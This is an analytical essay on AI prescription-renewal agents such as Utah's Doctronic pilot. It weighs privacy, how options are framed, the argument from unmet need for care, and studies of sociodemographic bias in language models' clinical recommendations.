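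Privacy can conflict with safety. An agent with the woman's full record could see her kidney results, but the company would also receive notes about a miscarriage or a psychiatric admission decades ago. It would be better for the agent to fetch only the readings and test results needed for the drug.

### Who frames the choice

A patient who has agreed to use an agent still has to make decisions about her treatment, and the way the agent presents the options can influence those decisions. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people, including doctors, were more willing to choose surgery for lung cancer when they read the chance of surviving rather than the equivalent chance of dying.

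The dizzy woman could lower her dose, change drugs or carry on as she is. An agent that starts with "your tablets protect you from a stroke" will probably get a different answer from one that starts with her risk of a broken hip. Doctors also steer patients, often without meaning to, but an agent may use the same wording with everyone. Consistent wording also makes the effect easier to study, because a developer could change the order of the options for a random half of patients and compare the two groups' choices.

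An agent's permissions can also limit a patient's choices. Utah's renewal system is not allowed to change doses, so a woman who would accept higher blood pressure to feel steadier on her feet can only renew, stop or ask for a doctor. If the agent never mentions that a lower dose is possible, she may not think to ask a doctor about it.

Respecting self-determination also requires noticing when a decision belongs to someone else. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Mayo Clinic in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, using 44 invented yes-or-no cases about matters such as refusing treatment, confidentiality and consent for children. GPT-4o agreed with the majority view of five doctors in 27 cases and Llama 3.1 in 26. Gemini 1.5 agreed in 22, which was no better than chance.

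In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini answered that the surgeon could operate because the operation was in the girl's interest, and overlooked the need for her parents' consent.

The researchers then revised their prompts until they could not remove any more disagreements, and the models' answers matched the doctors' in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases. This probably overstates the improvement, because they tested the revised prompts on the same cases they had used to revise them. The revised question about the girl also asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent", which gives away the answer. In a clinic, nobody will rephrase the situation for the agent. All three models are now old, and current ones may well detect more problems.

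A patient's right to choose also should not depend on who the patient is. *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare* describes a test of nine models on 100 scenarios that each required a choice between two conflicting ethical principles. Adding details about the patient's background, from a list of 53, changed which principle the models favoured.

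### The argument from unmet need

Many supporters accept these shortcomings because they think the alternative is worse:

1. Many people have no doctor, or cannot see one soon enough.
2. Untreated illness harms them.
3. An imperfect agent is better for them than no care.
4. States should therefore allow agents to treat them.

Estimates of how many people have no doctor vary widely. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, citing a 2023 scorecard by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation. The national figures in the memorandum range from 9.7 per cent, in a federal survey, to about 25 per cent, in a survey by the research group KFF. They probably differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. The federal report concerns having a usual place to go for care, and someone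 can have a regular clinic but no regular doctor.

These figures are also a poor guide to how many people need the pilot. KFF found that nearly half of adults under 30 have no primary care doctor, but many people that age take no regular medicine. Doctronic only renews existing prescriptions, so everyone it serves has already seen a prescriber. It can most help people whose prescriptions run out before they can get an appointment, and none of the three figures measures how many there are.

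Going without treatment can be dangerous. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and skips doses in the meantime. The memorandum attributes about 125,000 US deaths a year to missed medication, along with $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. It cites a 2014 article by Iuga and McGuire, but the death figure was already circulating in the 1990s, so it is not a recent measurement. The figure also covers people who forget their tablets, can't afford them or dislike the side effects, while faster renewals help only those who have run out. Doctronic calls running out one of the most common reasons for missed doses but gives no number.

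Comparing the agent with no care is relevant only for patients who would otherwise go without. Most US states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill, and Doctronic sells video visits with a doctor, day or night, for $39. The office cites such alternatives in the pilot's defence, but they also weaken the argument that patients need the agent. However, an emergency refill does not last long, and $39 is a lot of money for some patients.

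A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on who uses the service. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients who would otherwise go without their drug, the agent prevents 10 serious harms. For every 1,000 who would otherwise have seen a clinician, it causes 1 extra harm. If a share *s* of its users would have gone without, the net benefit per 1,000 users is

10*s* − (1 − *s*)

This is positive when *s* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. For a riskier drug with 10 extra harms per 1,000, more than half of users must be people who would otherwise go without. The office acknowledges that it does not know how Doctronic's users differ from other patients. Doctronic could learn a lot by asking each user what they would have done without the service.

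The arrangement could be unfair even if the agent helps everyone who uses it. Doctronic's July page lists renewals as free for now, so a patient who cannot afford $39 for a video visit has a strong reason to choose the software. Over time, wealthier patients might see doctors while poorer ones get only the software. Banning the agent would not give anybody a doctor, but an insurer or a state might use the agent as a reason to spend less on clinics, and the shortage that justified a temporary measure would then become permanent. Utah's agreement can be extended only once, for up to 12 months, but that limit would not relieve the shortage.

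The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that a state has good reason to allow an agent to handle low-risk renewals where many patients would otherwise go without. The state should also require a free review by a doctor for anyone who asks, and track whether waiting times for human care are getting longer.

### The same illness in different patients

The argument from need also depends on agents working as well for people who lack care as for everyone else. Researchers test this by writing a medical case, changing only the description of the patient and comparing a model's answers.

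*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a 2025 study in which nine models answered questions about 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The researchers plan to simulate multi-step conversations next, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. This would be closer to how a health agent works.

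Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ groups, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41 to 73 per cent of cases for similar groups.

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 cases with 33 patient descriptions and a neutral version. The models were less likely to refer some marginalised patients for mental health care, by 12.2 percentage points for Black transgender women and 7.7 points for homeless patients. The differences shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, so an agent that asks better questions might also treat patients more equally. Because the two studies found differences in opposite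 directions, a developer cannot simply instruct a model to refer fewer marginalised patients.

The best evidence against a general racial bias comes from pain treatment. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models cases in which the patient was Black, White, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. The cases either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study showed a statistically reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Every difference in rated pain was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and in a smaller study the researchers could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

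The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White man received the higher dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses. Two hospitals with different agents could therefore treat identical patients very differently, even if neither agent is biased.

Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer when nothing about the patient has changed. Earlier research they cite found rates from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, depending on the model. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of sex bias in emergency triage, set out to test whether swapping the patient's sex changed more than 5 per cent of answers, a threshold that some models would exceed by chance. Changes that consistently go in one direction are better evidence of bias. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a study of over 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, in which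 identical cases received a less urgent rating about 2.1 per cent more often when the patient was a woman.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Young and Matthews did not vary income, housing or sexuality, which produced some of the largest differences in other studies. They also cite a triage audit in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Models may have become more careful about race than about other things that carry stigma.

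Language may still matter in some systems. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), a model rated the danger almost equally in six languages but recommended the emergency department in 9 of 30 runs in English, 4 of 30 in Spanish and none in Hindi or Japanese. The samples were small. The researchers attribute the difference to the model guessing where a patient lives from the language. If they are right, a Hindi speaker in Salt Lake City could get advice meant for someone in India.

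*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own words, even if they mention neither race nor income. Tests that only add a race or income label to a tidy case would miss this problem, which matters for agents that interview patients because they rarely get tidy cases.

Doctors do not treat patients equally either. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. An agent could be fairer than current care, but a health service would have to measure disparities in both to find out.

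Utah's agreement requires monthly counts of accepted and denied renewals but does not specifically require a breakdown by patient group. Even with one, the early numbers would be too small to compare groups reliably. If 25 of the first 250 patients spoke Spanish at home and the system escalated 28 per cent of their requests, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. The state could learn more by having testers submit the same fictional request under different names, in different languages and with different housing situations, before launch and after every update.
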